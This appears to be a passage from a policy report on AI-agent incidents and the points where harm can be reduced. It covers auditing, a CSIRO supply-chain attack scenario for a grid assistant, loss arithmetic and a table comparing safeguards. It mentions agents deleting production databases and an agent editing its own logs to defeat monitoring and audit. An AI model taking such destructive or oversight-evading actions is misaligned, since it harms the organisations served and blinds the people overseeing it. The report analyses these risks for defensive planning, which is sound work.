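Much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose agents caused them. An independent auditor could choose what to examine, whereas OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to one week.

Audits work best against slow, silent failures such as the benefits agent's. An auditor who checks permissions and tries to restore a backup before deployment might also prevent a sudden deletion or limit its damage. None of the rules in the table specifically requires an outsider to recheck an agent's everyday decisions. The US agencies recommend external auditors, but only as a voluntary practice.

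Who pays an auditor greatly affects how far the audit can be trusted. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work, the reports became more truthful and the factories polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than an agent's judgement, so the result may not carry over fully to AI audits. But it suggests that an audit deserves less trust when the AI developer commissions it, pays for it and limits its scope.

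### How the failures feed one another

Thapa and colleagues work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and their 2026 paper is useful for showing how the four failures combine. They describe risk to critical infrastructure along five dimensions:

- Capability emergence: AI gives attackers and defenders new abilities.
- Infiltration pathways: an attacker gets in through data, models or suppliers.
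- Cross-system propagation: a failure spreads through shared models, data or connections.
- Control authority: people formally in charge lose the ability to steer what happens.
- Response capacity: an organisation may lack the staff, tools and plans to detect, contain and repair the damage.

Their main scenario involves the power-grid assistant described earlier:

1. An attacker tampers with something the assistant relies on, such as a supplier's documentation or a model update.
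2. During a period of stress on the grid, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks plausible but is unsafe.
3. The operator is short of time, tired of alerts and missing information, and accepts the advice because it seems to follow procedure.
4. The action puts more strain on neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same wrong information.
5. Diagnosis is slow, because it isn't clear whether the supplier or the grid company is responsible and neither has a plan for this sort of incident.

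The scenario starts as a security incident, which the operator fails to catch because of automation bias. If neighbouring companies use the same assistant, the incident becomes a correlated failure. The assistant never exceeds its authority, because it only gives advice. An agent with permission to switch equipment would skip the third step, where a person has the last chance to object.

The scenario is hypothetical, and the evidence behind its steps is uneven. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, 157 deal with new capabilities and only 23 with spread between systems. They warn that these counts show what researchers have written about, not how often these things happen. Their most useful claim is that the capacity to respond to incidents also prevents them. A company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use, or who may overrule them, is easier to break into and slower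 to recover.

Lost skill and a shared fault together also do much more harm than either would alone. Suppose an unsafe setting costs a grid company $100,000 an hour until somebody notices. Practised staff notice after two hours, but staff who have come to rely on the assistant take eight. Repairs then take ten hours if one company is affected, or 20 on average if four companies are waiting for the same supplier's engineers. During repairs, each company loses $50,000 an hour if it has a working manual fallback and $200,000 an hour if it doesn't.

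| | Fault at one company | Same fault at four |
|---|---|---|
| Practised staff, working fallback | $0.7 million | $4.8 million |
| Staff out of practice, decayed fallback | $2.8 million | $19.2 million |

Sharing the fault adds $4.1 million to the smallest loss, and lost skill adds $2.1 million. If the two effects were additive, the worst case would cost $6.9 million. It costs nearly three times as much because the slower detection and costlier repairs happen at all four companies, and the repairs take twice as long. The numbers are invented, but the effects would multiply with other numbers too. A regulator who assesses each company separately would see only the losses in the left-hand column.

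A national emergency switch could produce the same combination. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment to the British bill that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or somebody turned it into a weapon. The government resisted the amendment, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). Turning off a widely used model would stop AI agents at many hospitals and banks at the same moment, so it would be safe only if those organisations had kept their manual fallbacks.

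### The intervention points compared

An intervention point is a stage between the decision to deploy an agent and the final harm, where someone can act to reduce that harm. The table uses the short names "security", "authority", "shared" and "skill" for the four failures. As before, r is the rate of harm during a failure and k the rate during recovery. For a shared failure, both are totals across all affected organisations. The last two columns are judgements, because nobody has compared these measures empirically.

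| Intervention point | Who acts | When | Failures it reduces | What changes in the harm model | Evidence (judgement) | Cost (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to deploy | Organisation | Before deployment | All four | Whether harm can start | Weak; mostly reasoning | The agent's benefits |
| Permissions | Organisation | Before the first action | Security, authority | Whether harm starts; r | Fairly strong; access set the limits of the damage at PocketOS and AWS | Low, but slows staff |
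| Approval of irreversible actions | Trained reviewers | Before each such action | Security, authority | Whether harm starts | Mixed; busy reviewers miss errors | High |
| Outside audit | Independent auditors | Before deployment, then at intervals | Authority, skill, some security | Detection time | Moderate in other fields, little for agents | Moderate |
| Supplier diversity | Buyers and regulators | Years ahead | Shared | r and k | Weak; hidden dependencies remain | High |
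| Supplier supervision | Regulators | Before and after failures | Shared | r and recovery time | Weak; no data on results | Moderate |
| Staged updates | Suppliers | Before most customers have the update | Shared | r | Fairly strong for sudden crashes, none for dormant bugs | Low, plus extra exposure to attack |
| Monitoring | Organisation | After the first wrong action | All four | Detection time | Mixed; often late in 2026 | Moderate and permanent |
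| Shutdown | Organisation | After detection | Security, authority | Containment time | Moderate; Knight Capital had no procedure for it | Lost service |
| Reports and notice | Operators and regulators | After detection | Security, authority, shared | Detection time elsewhere | Moderate; a few clear cases | Low, plus legal risk |
| Backups and manual fallback | Organisation | Prepared early, used late | Security, shared, skill | Recovery time and k | Strong for backups, weaker for fallback | Low for backups, high for trained staff |

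In the two worked examples, halving the detection time cuts the benefits agency's loss from $54 million to $27 million but does not help the payments company, where the agent finished deleting the database within seconds. That company needs tighter permissions or a tested backup instead.

A measure that changes r and one that changes detection time also multiply each other's effect. If the benefits agency halves its detection time and a limit on refusals halves the daily harm, its loss falls to a quarter, or $13.5 million. Two mediocre safeguards can therefore reduce the loss as much as one very good one, provided the same weakness doesn't defeat both. For instance, an agent that can edit its own logs could undermine both the monitoring and the audit.

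### Disputes over priorities

Regulators and organisations can't fund all eleven points equally, and people disagree about what should come first.

The best argument for concentrating on rare, extreme harms rather than frequent, moderate ones is that a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion costs as much on average as 18 or 19 benefits failures a year, and nobody can apply the lessons after an irreversible disaster. The best reply is that nobody can tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.001%, and at 0.001% the average yearly loss is smaller than the loss from a single benefits failure. Moderate failures also happen often enough for people to test which safeguards work, and if Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right, an extreme failure would begin with moderate ones. Permissions and fallbacks help against both kinds of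 harm, so the dispute is less important for a hospital than for a regulator who must decide whether to send inspectors to AI developers or to benefits offices.

**Developers or deployers.** The case for concentrating on developers is that there are only a few leading ones, and when one fixes a flaw in its model, the fix reaches every organisation that uses it. Developers also hold full records of a model's reasoning, which even AISI lacked when it investigated its own test. The case for concentrating on deployers is that they decide what an agent can access. A developer can't know whether a customer's agent schedules lunches or cancer operations. A token with narrower permissions would have made the PocketOS deletion impossible, whereas a better model might only have made it less likely. The US practices and the California law deal mainly with developers, while DORA and NIS2 deal mainly with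 the organisations that provide services. An agent can easily go untested if developers and deployers each assume that the other has tested it.

**Fixed rules or case-by-case assessment.** A fixed rule is quick to apply at any hour and hard for a manager to argue away under commercial pressure. A small hospital can follow one without employing anyone who could write a safety case. But the same permission can be trivial in one place and deadly in another, and any rule detailed enough to cover both will soon be out of date. CISA's directive is a reasonable compromise because it reduces risk assessment to four questions with a deadline attached. Beardsley credits it with explaining for the first time why some flaws get such short deadlines. Four questions wouldn't be enough for an agent that switches equipment on a power grid. A full assessment seems worth the delay in that case, since the grid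 company can keep using human operators in the meantime.
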